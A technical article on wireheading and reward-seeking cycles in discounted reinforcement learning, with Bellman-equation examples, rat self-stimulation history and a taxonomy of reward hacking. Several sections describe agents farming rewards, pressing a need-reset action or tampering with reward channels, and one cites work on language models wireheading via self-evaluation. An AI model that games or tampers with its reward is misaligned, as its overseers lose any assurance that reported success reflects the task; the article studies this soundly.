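# Wireheading and reward-seeking cycles in discounted reinforcement learning agents

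## Discounted reward, value functions and the meaning of wireheading

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from a reward, a number it receives after each action. Designers choose the reward so that doing the task well produces a high total, but an agent can also raise the total in other ways. It may find a short cycle of actions that yields reward each time and repeat it indefinitely, ignoring the task and all other rewards. Or it may gain access to the sensor, program or memory cell that produces the reward and raise the number there, which is called wireheading. Both outcomes depend on how the agent adds up rewards over time, and that sum has a standard mathematical form.

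### States, actions and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). A state describes the agent's situation, for example the positions of a robot and a key in a grid. In each state the agent chooses an action. The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function R(s,a) gives the expected reward for taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is stationary if the rule does not change with time.

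"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so an agent that returns to an earlier state faces the same problem as before. Murphy (2025) points out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* that a designer can always put more of the past into the state, which makes the assumption less restrictive than it looks. For instance, if a coin gives reward only once, the state must record whether the agent has already taken it.

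### Why an endless sum stays finite

The return of a path is the sum of its discounted rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its return is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. The terms after the first add up to γS, so S = 1 + γS and therefore S = 1/(1−γ). The return is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Most of the value comes early. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps contribute about 6.5 of the 10, and the first fifty contribute about 9.95.

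If no single reward exceeds M, the same argument shows that no path has a return above M/(1−γ). Without discounting, a path that gives a reward of 1 per step and a path that gives 2 per step both have infinite total reward, so the totals cannot be used to rank them.

One can read γ as a measure of impatience. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. One can also read 1−γ as the probability that the interaction stops at each step. The interaction then lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, so an agent that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 plans as if the interaction would last about two seconds on average.

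### The Bellman equation in a two-state world

The value function V gives the expected return from each state. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the maximum, over the actions available there, of the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. This replaces an infinite sum with a condition on single steps. For a finite MDP with γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution.

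In a world with two states, A and B, an agent can stay where it is or cross to the other state. Staying gives a reward of 1 in A and 2 in B, and crossing gives 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying in B forever is worth 2/(1−0.9) = 20. From A, crossing immediately and then staying in B is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, while staying in A forever is worth only 10. The values V(A) = 18 and V(B) = 20 satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. In A, staying one more step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, less than the 18 from crossing. In B, staying is worth 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, more than the 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 from crossing back.

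A computer can find such values by value iteration, which starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. Starting from zero, the first round gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 2. In the second round, staying in A has a higher estimated value than crossing, 1.9 against 1.8. In the third, crossing is higher, 3.42 against 2.71, because the estimate for B now includes two rewards instead of one. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

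The best policy here is already a reward cycle, a closed path that the agent repeats and that gives reward on each lap. This cycle is the shortest possible, a single state that leads back to itself. An agent that starts in A leaves at once and never collects A's reward, although that reward stays available forever. The choice depends on γ. At γ = 0.4, staying in A is worth 1.67 and crossing only 1.33, so the agent stays in A. Murphy notes that any finite MDP has at least one best policy that is deterministic. One can read it off the value function by taking the best action in each state, so it does not depend on the time step.

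### Tasks that continue and tasks that end

The two-state world is a continuing task, meaning the interaction never ends. For such tasks, the main alternative to discounting is average reward, the long-run reward per step. In an episodic task, the interaction stops when the agent enters a terminal state. Formally, this state leads only to itself and gives zero reward, so even a finished episode is a loop.

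Murphy's example of an episodic task has five cells in a column. The two end cells are terminal, and entering the bottom one gives a reward of 1. From the middle cell, the agent can go straight down or go up one cell before heading down. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.729. With γ = 1, both routes are worth 1, so maximizing reward doesn't favor the shorter one. The undiscounted sum stays finite here because the reward comes only once. With γ = 0, both routes are worth 0 because the reward is more than one step away.

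### The best policy and the policy that an algorithm finds

So far the agent has known in advance how its whole environment works. A learning agent usually sees only samples, in which it takes an action, receives a reward and observes the next state. In temporal-difference learning, a common method, the agent moves its value estimate for the state it just left part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the next state.

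This can go wrong even in the two-state world. Suppose an agent begins in A with all its estimates at zero, happens to stay first, and from then on always takes the action with the higher estimate. Its estimate for staying climbs towards 10 while its estimate for crossing remains at zero, so it never discovers that crossing is worth 18. Random exploration helps, but Murphy describes a method that takes a fixed share of its actions at random and so learns only the best policy with that much randomness, which is generally not the best policy overall. The guarantees are weaker still with neural networks, where some value-based methods may diverge and methods that adjust the policy directly may stop at a local optimum.

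*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how large the gap can be in practice. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Besides the task reward, it received a bonus for relieving three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. In some runs, the agent could also take an action that reset all three needs to zero, and the reward function counted the reset as relief. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that changes a neural-network policy in small steps, learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it.

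The reward favoured reaching the goal over that failure. An episode that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, while on each of 200 sampled layouts Metoyer found a path to the goal that earned at least 1.46. On the best path, the agent pressed the reset once or twice before reaching the goal. The comparison is somewhat generous to the best policy, which sees the whole grid, while the trained agent saw only a seven-by-seven patch of cells. Still, the trained policies remained close to random choice, which is a failure of learning. A theorem that wireheading maximises some reward therefore does not show that agents trained on that reward will wirehead, and an agent that wireheads may be far from maximising its reward.

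### Where the word comes from

The idea of wireheading comes from experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that a weak current in certain parts of a rat's brain acted as a reward. According to Olds's own account, reprinted in Thompson (1999), *James Olds*, the discovery was an accident. An electrode missed its target, and the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the current. Olds then starved the rat for a day and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at both ends. It stopped halfway down one arm, where the current came on, and never reached the food. A rat given a lever stimulated itself about once every five seconds.

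Later figures are more extreme. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports rates of up to 7,000 presses an hour at the most effective site. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. At other sites the rats became sated. A rat that pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for one hour a day pressed only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the pedal all day. The common story that rats forget to eat and sleep is therefore true of only some electrode positions.

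The word comes from Larry Niven's science fiction story "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), in which "wireheads" feed current to the pleasure centre of their own brains. Writers on artificial intelligence adopted the term because the parallel is close. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) writes that the rat's bar and wire correspond precisely to the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, including its reward. Hibbard adds that there is no such exact parallel for agents without a reward signal.

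### Farming and wireheading

An agent in Metoyer's grid can exploit the reward function by farming or by wireheading. In farming, the agent repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again, because every pick-up relieves a need. The key really moves and the reward function computes what its designer wrote, but the designer did not foresee the repetition. A game-playing boat that circles through bonus targets instead of finishing its race is also farming. In wireheading, the agent presses the reset, and the need variables that the reward function reads fall to zero even though the agent has not picked up a key or opened a door. An algorithm can learn either exploit even if it brings no net gain in reward. At the fastest need growth that Metoyer trained, farming policies from nine runs earned an average of −0.94, since grabbing the key relieved one need while the other two kept growing.

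Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a formal test for distinguishing task-focused actions from wireheading. An action is task-focused if it affects what the agent observes only by changing the state of the world. A wireheading action affects the observation, and the reward computed from it, by another route. The test depends on what counts as the state. If the state includes the memory cell that stores the reward, then overwriting the cell is a change of state, and the Bellman equation treats it like any other. The equation contains only the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. It omits the true reward, which is the number the designer meant the agent to receive, so the designer has to distinguish task-focused actions from wireheading outside the agent's calculation.

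Designers and theorists define wireheading differently. Africa and Ting treat it as part of reward hacking, the general term for collecting reward in unintended ways. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates gaming a reward function from reward tampering, and divides tampering into changes to the function and changes to its inputs. A forum post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, uses the word most narrowly, only for interference with the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm. One commenter on the post would group all three kinds of interference under one name.

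| Exploit | Metoyer | Everitt and colleagues | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping and re-grabbing a key | Farming | Gaming, outside reward tampering | Specification gaming |
| Falsifying what the reward function reads | Wireheading | Input tampering | Input tampering |
| Rewriting the reward function | Wireheading | Function tampering, sometimes "wireheading" | Function tampering |
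| Overwriting the function's output | Wireheading | Function tampering, sometimes "wireheading" | Wireheading |

Other papers draw the lines differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking by whether the designer has to repair the reward or the environment, and calls the boundary fuzzy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) treats wireheading and reward tampering as synonyms for the direct manipulation of reward channels. That broad sense, which covers the last three rows of the table, suits the study of reward cycles best, because in all three the agent receives reward without doing anything the reward was supposed to measure. It is still useful to separate wireheading from farming because, as Africa and Ting point out, a better reward function can stop farming, whereas wireheading calls for a design in which the agent does not control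 its reward signal.

A rat that keeps pressing its pedal is also in a reward cycle, one press long, so wireheading is in this sense a special case of a reward cycle. The first question is whether an agent that maximises discounted reward ends up in a loop at all. If it does, the next questions are which loop it enters and which rewards it forgoes, when the best loop involves manipulating its own reward signal, and what, if anything, prevents that.

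## How often a discounted agent collects each reward

In a finite world without chance, an agent with a fixed policy either never collects a given reward, collects it once, or keeps collecting it forever. This is because the world has a limited number of states and the agent always does the same thing in the same state.

### Why the path must close

Suppose a world has n states, each action leads to one definite next state, and the agent follows a stationary deterministic policy. Call the states along its path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The list from s₀ to sₙ has n+1 entries but the world has only n states, so by the pigeonhole principle some state must appear more than once.

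Let sⱼ be the first state in the sequence that repeats an earlier one, sᵢ. The agent takes the same action in sⱼ as in sᵢ, and the action has the same result, so sⱼ₊₁ equals sᵢ₊₁, and the same holds for every later step. From step i onward, the agent therefore repeats a cycle of L = j−i states. It visits each state before sᵢ once, each state on the cycle every L steps, and all other states never. If each reward belongs to a state, the agent likewise collects each reward once, every L steps, or never.

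The argument doesn't depend on discounting, positive rewards or a sensible policy, so even an agent that acts absurdly ends in a cycle. It also applies to an optimal agent, because at least one optimal policy is stationary and deterministic. Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, explain that randomising gains nothing because the value of a random mixture of actions is an average of the values of the individual actions, so the best single action is at least as good.

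One can draw the policy as a graph, with a dot for each state and an arrow to the state that comes next. Every dot has exactly one outgoing arrow. Goenka, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs*, describe the result as a set of separate pieces, each with a single cycle and paths that lead into it. They call the route from a given start a path-cycle, and it fully determines the value of that start:

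V(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁱ⁻¹rᵢ₋₁ + γⁱ (rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + … + γᴸ⁻¹rⱼ₋₁) / (1 − γᴸ)

The terms before the bracket are the rewards the agent collects before it enters the cycle. The bracket is the reward from one lap, and dividing it by 1−γᴸ adds the discounted rewards from all later laps.

Post and Ye bounded how often a policy uses actions on paths and cycles, after discounting. They start one agent in each of the n states, let all the agents follow the policy, and add up the discounted number of times they use each action. This total is between 1 and n for an action on a path, and between 1/(1−γ) and n/(1−γ) for an action on a cycle. In a world of 20 states with γ = 0.99, the total is at most 20 for a path action and at least 100 for a cycle action.

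### What a repeated reward is worth

Bertram, Yang and Wei (2018), in *Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards*, worked out what this means for the value function. They consider deterministic worlds that never end, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the rewards are attached to states and are never negative. Their standard example is a grid in which the agent must move up, down, left or right at every step.

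Suppose only state g has a reward, r, and the shortest cycle through g, which Bertram and colleagues call the minimum cycle, has length φ. In the grid, φ is 2 because the agent can step away from g and then step back. An agent that begins in g and returns every φ steps receives r + γ^φ r + γ^(2φ) r + …, which adds up to r/(1−γ^φ). If it begins δ steps away from g, each reward arrives δ steps later, so the value is γ^δ r/(1−γ^φ).

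A repeated reward is worth less to the agent when the cycle is longer. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 10 if the agent can collect it at every step, 5.26 if each lap takes two steps, and 1.54 if each lap takes ten. A reward on a ten-step lap therefore has to be about 6.5 times as large to match one that the agent can collect by staying in place. A discounted agent tends to favour states where it can stay and keep receiving reward, whatever the designer meant that reward to measure.

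When there are several rewards, the value function has a peak at each one. Bertram and colleagues distinguish three kinds of peak by how the agent collects the reward.

| Peak | How the agent collects the reward | Value at the reward's cell | Example in a grid at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forever, with no other reward on the cycle | r/(1−γ^φ) | A reward of 5: 26.32 |
| Combined | Forever, with a second reward on the same cycle | The sum of both baseline values, each discounted for distance | 5 next to 3, counted from the 5: 26.32 + 0.9 × 15.79 = 40.53 |
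| Delta | Once, on the way to somewhere else | r plus the value that the cell already has from other rewards | A reward of 1, six steps from the single 5: 1 + 13.99 = 14.99 |

The proof of the sum rule for combined peaks covers only rewards in neighbouring cells of a grid. There the agent steps back and forth between the two cells and collects one of the rewards at every step.

### A corridor with three rewards

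An agent moves along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 12. At each step it must move one cell left or right, and at the ends it can only turn back. Cells 0 and 4 each have a reward of 1, and cell 10 has a reward of 5. The agent collects a cell's reward on every step it spends there. It starts in cell 3, and its discount factor is γ = 0.9.

Bertram and colleagues' Exact algorithm calculates values from the highest peak down. The baseline peaks are 5.26 at cells 0 and 4 and 26.32 at cell 10, so the algorithm starts at cell 10 and spreads its value outwards, multiplying by 0.9 for each step. This alone gives cell 4 a value of 13.99 and cell 0 a value of 9.18. Both exceed 5.26, so the agent would lose value by staying around either small reward. The algorithm then adds the reward at cell 4 as a delta peak, 1 + 13.99 = 14.99, and spreads this value outwards too. Finally, it calculates the value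 of cell 0 as 1 + 0.9⁴ × 14.99 = 10.83.

From cell 3 the agent steps right, which is worth 0.9 × 14.99 = 13.49. It collects the reward in cell 4 once, walks on to cell 10, and then steps back and forth between cell 10 and a neighboring cell forever. It never collects the reward in cell 0, because going there first would delay the reward of 5 in cell 10 by six steps and be worth only 0.9³ × 10.83 = 7.90.

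The agent should either leave a loop at once or repeat it forever. From cell 4, stepping to cell 5 and back yields one more reward of 1, but it delays a value of 14.99 by two steps, which lowers that value by 0.19 × 14.99 = 2.85. The agent should therefore leave at once. In general, let W be the value of moving on. A lap of φ steps that yields a reward of r is worth adding if r + γ^φ W > W, or equivalently if r/(1−γ^φ) > W. But r/(1−γ^φ) is the value of repeating the lap forever, so if one extra lap is worth adding, endless laps are better still.

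Alternating between two loops that share a state doesn't help either. Suppose that from the shared state one loop takes p steps and is worth A if repeated forever, and the other takes q steps and is worth B. Taking them in turn is worth

[(1−γᵖ) A + γᵖ(1−γ^q) B] / (1−γᵖ⁺^q)

The weights on A and B add up to 1, so the result cannot exceed the larger of the two. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the matching result for average reward by splitting any closed route into simple cycles, which visit no state twice per lap, and keeping the one with the highest average.

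Bertram and colleagues checked Exact against value iteration on randomly generated grids, and the two methods agreed. In timing tests with 1,000 reward layouts for each setting, Exact's running time did not depend on γ, whereas value iteration took longer as γ rose. In a companion paper, *Memoryless Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards*, Bertram and Wei (2018) store only the ordered list of peaks and compute a cell's value when the agent needs it, so the time and memory required no longer grow with the size of the grid.

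### Theorem 8 and the missing zero

Bertram and colleagues state the general result in their Theorem 8. Under a given policy, the agent collects each reward either once or infinitely often. The only rewards it collects infinitely often are those in the minimum cycle of a local maximum of the value function, meaning a state whose value is at least as high as that of every neighbour.

The theorem omits a count of zero because it covers every starting state. A policy specifies an action for every state, including those with rewards, and an agent that starts on a reward collects it at least once. In the corridor, an agent that starts in cell 0 collects the reward there once and leaves. An agent that starts next to it, in cell 1, does better by walking away, which is worth 10.92, than by stepping left, which is worth 9.75. The agent therefore never collects the cell 0 reward from twelve of the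 thirteen possible starts. For one particular agent, the correct form is "never, once or forever".

A final cycle always contains a local maximum, but the agent doesn't always stay at a local maximum it reaches. The proof by Bertram and colleagues needs more care here, because it treats the best path as a climb to ever higher values that ends in a cycle at a local maximum. Suppose the reward in cell 4 is 2 instead of 1. The cell is now worth 15.99, more than cell 3 (14.39) and cell 5 (15.54), so it is a local maximum. The agent still leaves, because from cell 5 it does better to go on to cell 6, which is worth 17.27, than to go back. The value falls for one step after the agent has taken the reward and then rises again.

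### How long the final cycle can be

Theorem 8 also implies that the agent ends up in the shortest cycle available at the peak. In a grid this is right, because the agent can reverse every move. The proof takes only a few lines. Let m be the state with the highest value on the agent's final cycle, x the next state and y the one after that. Rewards belong to states, so

V(x) = r(x) + γV(y).

The agent could also go back from x to m, which would be worth r(x) + γV(m). This cannot be more than V(x), since V(x) is the best the agent can do from x, so V(m) is at most V(y). But m has the highest value on the cycle, so V(y) is at most V(m), and the two are equal. Turning back at x is therefore as good as going on, so an agent that steps back and forth between m and x does as well as any other.

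If the agent can also stay in m, even this cycle is longer than necessary. Moving to x gives r(m) + γV(x), and staying gives r(m) + γV(m), which is at least as much. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this in a small example world. If the agent can stay in both of two neighbouring states, no reward function makes alternating between them the only best choice, but if it can stay in only one of them, alternating can be the best choice. If the reward is in the state the agent must leave, the agent gets it on every other step, and each unit of reward is worth 1/(1−γ²), counted from that state.

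The proof also works for negative rewards, but it fails if rewards are attached to actions. For example, suppose an agent in a ring of three cells gets a reward of 1 for each clockwise step and 0 for each counterclockwise step. The agent can reverse every move, but at γ = 0.9 circling clockwise forever is worth 10, while stepping back and forth is worth only 5.26.

It also fails if some moves are one-way. Suppose state A has a reward of 5. From A the agent can step to B, which has no reward, and back again. It can also go from A to C, from C to D and from D to A, but not in the opposite direction. C and D each have a reward of 4. At γ = 0.9 the two routes compare as follows:

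- A, B and back to A: 5/(1−0.9²) = 26.32
- A, C, D and back to A: (5 + 0.9×4 + 0.81×4)/(1−0.9³) = 43.69

The agent takes the three-step loop forever. A has the highest value of the four states, and its minimum cycle is the two-step one through B. So the agent collects the rewards in C and D infinitely often, although they lie outside that cycle. This world meets all the conditions that Bertram and colleagues list, since every state is reachable from every other and the rewards are non-negative and belong to states. Their claim about minimum cycles therefore also requires moves to be reversible. Moves are reversible in their grids, which would explain why the tests didn't reveal the problem.

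### Predicting the final cycle from the repeated rewards

Bertram and Wei (2018), in *Explainable Deterministic MDPs*, propose a rule for predicting where an agent will end up without working out its whole value function. They consider only the rewards that the agent could repeat, which are the baseline and combined peaks, and compute the value of each from the starting state. They call the peak with the largest value the dominant peak, and their Theorem 3 is that the agent will reach it. They leave out the delta peaks because the agent never ends at one. They also apply the rule to every state to divide a map into regions, one for each peak.

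The rule works in the corridor. From cell 3, the baseline peaks are worth 12.59 for cell 10, 4.74 for cell 4 and 3.84 for cell 0, and the agent ends at cell 10.

It fails when two final cycles are close in value and a one-time reward lies on the way to one of them. For example, the agent might start in a long corridor, again with γ = 0.9. A reward of 5 is five steps to the left, a reward of 4.9 is five steps to the right, and a one-time reward of 1 is two steps to the right.

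| Route | Value from the start |
|---|---|
| Left to the 5, and stay near it | 0.9⁵ × 5/0.19 = 15.54 |
| Right to the 4.9, not counting the 1 | 0.9⁵ × 4.9/0.19 = 15.23 |
| Right to the 4.9, collecting the 1 on the way | 15.23 + 0.9² × 1 = 16.04 |
| Right to the 1, then back to the 5 on the left | 0.9² × (1 + 0.9⁷ × 5/0.19) = 11.01 |

The best path goes right, even though under the rule the agent should end on the left, since 15.54 is more than 15.23. The left-hand cycle leads by only 0.31, while the one-time reward of 1 adds 0.81 to the route on the right. Any one-time reward above about 0.38 in that cell would be enough to make the right-hand route better.

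In their proof, Bertram and Wei assume what they needed to prove, that the agent moves towards the dominant peak. They show correctly that the peak is still dominant after the agent moves one step closer to it, and by repeating this argument they conclude that the agent arrives. But in the counterexample the best first step is to the right, away from the dominant left-hand peak. After that step, the left-hand peak is worth 13.99 and the right-hand one 16.92, so by the same rule the right-hand peak is now dominant.

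Under Bertram and Wei's second rule, Theorem 4, the agent collects a one-time reward (a delta peak) if its value from the start exceeds that of the dominant peak. Here that value is 16.04, so the agent should collect the 1. Together, the two rules imply that the agent goes right for the 1 and then turns round to settle at the 5, which is the worst of the four routes in the table.

The Exact algorithm handles this world correctly. It processes the 5, then the 4.9, and then adds the 1 to the value its cell already has, so the value of 16.04 reaches the starting cell. The error comes only from dropping the delta peaks. Dropping them is still safe if the dominant peak's lead is larger than the discounted sum of all the one-time rewards that the agent could collect on the way to a rival. Otherwise, one has to compare whole routes, because a one-time reward can determine which reward the agent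 goes on collecting forever.

### Computing the best cycle

A best final cycle always exists, but policy iteration, a standard algorithm, may take a long time to find it. Policy iteration starts with any policy, computes its values, switches to actions that look better under those values, and repeats until no switch helps. The usual version, which goes back to Howard, switches the action in every state that can improve, all at once. Dantzig's rule switches it only in the state with the largest gain.

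Post and Ye proved that Dantzig's rule is fast in deterministic worlds. With n states and m actions in total, it takes at most on the order of n³m² log² n rounds, whatever the discount factor. Their proof treats paths and cycles separately. For a given set of cycles, the algorithm soon finds the best paths, and then it has to change a cycle, which brings a large improvement.

Howard's version can be much slower. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, constructed worlds with at most two actions per state in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. The successive policies encode the binary numbers in order, so the algorithm must go through the whole sequence before it reaches the best policy. Goenka and colleagues had already shown that the number of path-cycles limits the number of rounds, because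 each improvement introduces a path-cycle that no earlier policy contained. With two actions per state, this limit grows by a factor of about 1.62 for each additional state, while the number of policies doubles.

This result has little bearing on an agent with γ = 0.9, because Zhong and Ye's construction needs a discount factor extremely close to 1, and Howard's version also takes a polynomial number of rounds for any fixed γ. But the result does show that an algorithm can be slow to find the best cycle even with a complete description of the world, which a learning agent lacks.

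### Worlds with chance

If actions have random results, the agent may go somewhere different after returning to a state, so the pigeonhole argument no longer applies as it stands, but a similar division still holds. Under a fixed policy, the world becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The lecture notes *Section 9 Recurrence and transience* classify each state by the probability m that the process, having started there, ever returns. If m is 1, the state is recurrent, and the process returns infinitely often. If m is less than 1, the state is transient. After each visit, the process has a 1−m chance of never returning, so the probability of exactly k returns is mᵏ(1−m) and the average number of returns is m/(1−m).

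Suppose the agent's attempts to step right from cell 4 in the corridor, which has a reward of 1, succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave it where it is. It then collects the reward once with probability 0.8, twice with probability 0.16, three times with probability 0.032, and so on, for an average of 1.25 times. The cell is worth 14.86 instead of 14.99, since the extra rewards don't make up for the delay.

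A closed class takes the place of the final cycle. It is a set of states that can all reach one another and that the process cannot leave. In a finite chain, every state in a closed class is recurrent and every other state is transient. The reason is again that there are only finitely many states, so a process that stays in a closed class forever must visit at least one of its states infinitely often. That state is recurrent, and the states in a class are either all recurrent or all transient.

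A loop will eventually end if each lap carries even a small fixed chance of leaving it for good. Suppose an agent collects a reward of 1 every two steps, and on each lap it has a one in a thousand chance of entering a state with no reward and no way out. It will collect the reward about a thousand times on average and then never again. At γ = 0.9, the loop is worth 5.24 with this risk and 5.26 without it, so an agent that maximises discounted reward is almost indifferent between a loop that lasts forever and one that is certain to end.

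Even when the starting state and policy are fixed, chance can determine which closed class the agent enters. If a random event sends the agent into one of two loops with equal probability, it collects each loop's reward forever in half of all runs and never in the other half.

### Which assumptions matter

Discounting alone does not produce cycles; the number of states also has to be finite. In a corridor that extends endlessly to the right and has a reward of 1 in every cell, an agent that always walks right collects each reward once and never repeats a state. Its return is 1/(1−γ), the same as for an agent that stays on a single reward of 1 forever. In an infinite world with random transitions, even a closed class can be transient. A random walk on a line is certain to return to its starting point if the odds of moving left and right are equal, but with unequal odds it eventually stops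 returning.

The result can also have little practical meaning in a very large finite world, because the proof guarantees a repeated state only within n steps. If the state of the 13-cell corridor also includes a counter that runs up to a million, n is 13 million. At γ = 0.99, discounting from the starting state multiplies the value of a cycle that starts after 1,000 steps by about 0.00004, so its rewards have almost no influence on what the agent does first. They matter again once the agent gets near the cycle.

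The result applies only to stationary policies. An agent that counts its visits can take the reward in cell 4 three times and then move on, which is worth 11.64 from that cell instead of 14.99. If the count has an upper limit, adding it to the state makes the result apply again, now to the larger set of states. An agent that is still learning may collect a reward any number of times, because its policy is changing. The result describes its behavior only after the policy stops changing.

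Finally, the reward has to be there again when the agent returns. The reward of 5 in cell 10 adds 26.32 to that cell's value only because it reappears every two steps. If it disappeared once taken, it would add 5 and could not be part of a cycle.

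## How the discount factor decides which cycle the agent enters

In the corridor, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 walks past the small reward in cell 4 and settles at the large one in cell 10. With a low enough γ, it would stay in cell 4's loop. Raising γ can therefore keep an agent out of a poor loop, but in other environments it prevents the agent from ever finishing its task.

### A near loop and a far one

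In cell 4 the agent collects the reward of 1 whatever it does next. It can then step away and back forever, or walk six cells to the reward of 5 and stay near that:

- Stay at cell 4: 1/(1−γ²) = 1 + γ²/(1−γ²)
- Move on to cell 10: 1 + 5γ⁶/(1−γ²)

Staying is worth more than moving on if γ² > 5γ⁶, which means γ⁴ < 1/5, or γ below about 0.669. At γ = 0.6, staying is worth 1.56 and moving on is worth 1.36. At γ = 0.7, staying is worth 1.96 and moving on is worth 2.15.

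The general rule follows from the value that Bertram and colleagues derive for a repeated reward. Suppose the agent stands on a reward r₁, a reward r₂ lies d steps away, and a lap takes φ steps at either place. The agent stays if

γ^(d−φ) < r₁/r₂

The exponent is d−φ because an agent that stays gets its next reward after φ steps, while one that leaves waits d steps.

The threshold rises with distance, so the same agent can end in different loops depending on where it starts. From cell 0, the reward of 5 is ten steps away, and the formula gives a threshold of 0.818. The true threshold is about 0.791 because the agent can collect the reward in cell 4 on the way. With γ = 0.75, an agent that starts in cell 4 goes on to cell 10, while one that starts in cell 0 stays near cell 0.

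### A loop and a final goal

Now suppose the alternative to the loop is to finish. At some point in its world, the agent can start a lap that pays c at once and brings it back after φ steps, or it can head for a final goal, after which there is no more reward. Let G be the value of heading for the goal, counted from that point. By the rule for leaving a loop in the corridor, a lap is worth taking exactly when

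c/(1−γ^φ) > G

If one lap is worth taking, so is every later one, and the agent never finishes.

Take c = 1, φ = 4 and a goal reward of 100 that is ten steps away, so that G = 100γ¹⁰.

| γ | Looping forever | Heading for the goal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.10 | Loop |
| 0.9 | 2.91 | 34.87 | Finish |
| 0.99 | 25.4 | 90.4 | Finish |
| 0.999 | 250.4 | 99.0 | Loop |

The agent finishes if γ is between about 0.643 and 0.9974. Below that range, discounting leaves the distant goal with too little value to matter, and above it, postponing the goal reduces its value by too little to outweigh the reward from another lap. At γ = 0.99, one lap earns a reward of 1 but lowers the goal's discounted value by 3.56. At γ = 0.999, the lap lowers that value by only 0.40, which is less than the reward.

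If 1−γ is the chance that the interaction stops at each step, an agent with γ = 0.999 can expect about a thousand steps, enough for some 250 laps. Given its reward, the agent is right to loop. Its best plan from the start is never to go to the goal, so it isn't putting the goal off. A larger goal reward would change this, but no fixed amount is enough for every discount factor. The reward would have to be about 253 at γ = 0.999 and about 2,500 at γ = 0.9999.

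### The limit of average reward

One can see what happens as γ approaches 1 by multiplying every value by 1−γ, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. A cycle that pays a total of C per lap of φ steps is worth roughly C/(1−γ^φ) near γ = 1. Since

1−γ^φ = (1−γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(φ−1)),

multiplying by 1−γ leaves a number that approaches C/φ, the average reward per step. A one-time reward r becomes (1−γ)r, which approaches zero. The distance to the cycle drops out too, because γ^d approaches 1.

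An agent with a discount factor close enough to 1 therefore enters the cycle with the highest average reward among those it can reach. In the corridor, cell 10 yields an average reward of 2.5 per step, and the other two rewards yield 0.5. In the example with the goal, the loop averages 0.25 per step and finishing averages 0, however large the goal reward is.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, with a reward of 5 on the left, a reward of 4.9 on the right and a one-time reward of 1 on the way right. At γ = 0.9, the one-time reward led the agent to enter the poorer cycle on the right. Above about 0.955, the agent goes left because the extra 0.1 on every second step adds up to more than the one-time reward. When γ is close enough to 1, one-time rewards affect the choice only between cycles with exactly the same average reward.

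An agent may prefer a small reward it can collect at every step to a large one it can collect only rarely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example with three states: a common state that the agent is slow to leave, an intermediate state where it can stay, and a goal state that gives a reward of M and sends it back to the common state. Suppose the reward function also gives M/20 at each step in the intermediate state, and the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state. An average round trip then takes 102 steps and yields 1.05M, or about 0.01M per step. Staying in the intermediate state yields 0.05M per step, so an agent that maximises average reward stays there instead of going on to the goal.

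Average reward is a crude criterion on its own because it ignores anything the agent gathers in finite time (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023, *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*). An agent that steps back and forth at cell 4 for a million steps and only then walks to cell 10 has the same average as one that walks there at once.

### Blackwell optimality

Blackwell optimality, introduced by David Blackwell in 1962, is a stricter criterion. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it maximises discounted reward for every γ between some threshold and 1. Such a policy also maximises average reward, without wasting time or needlessly passing up one-time rewards.

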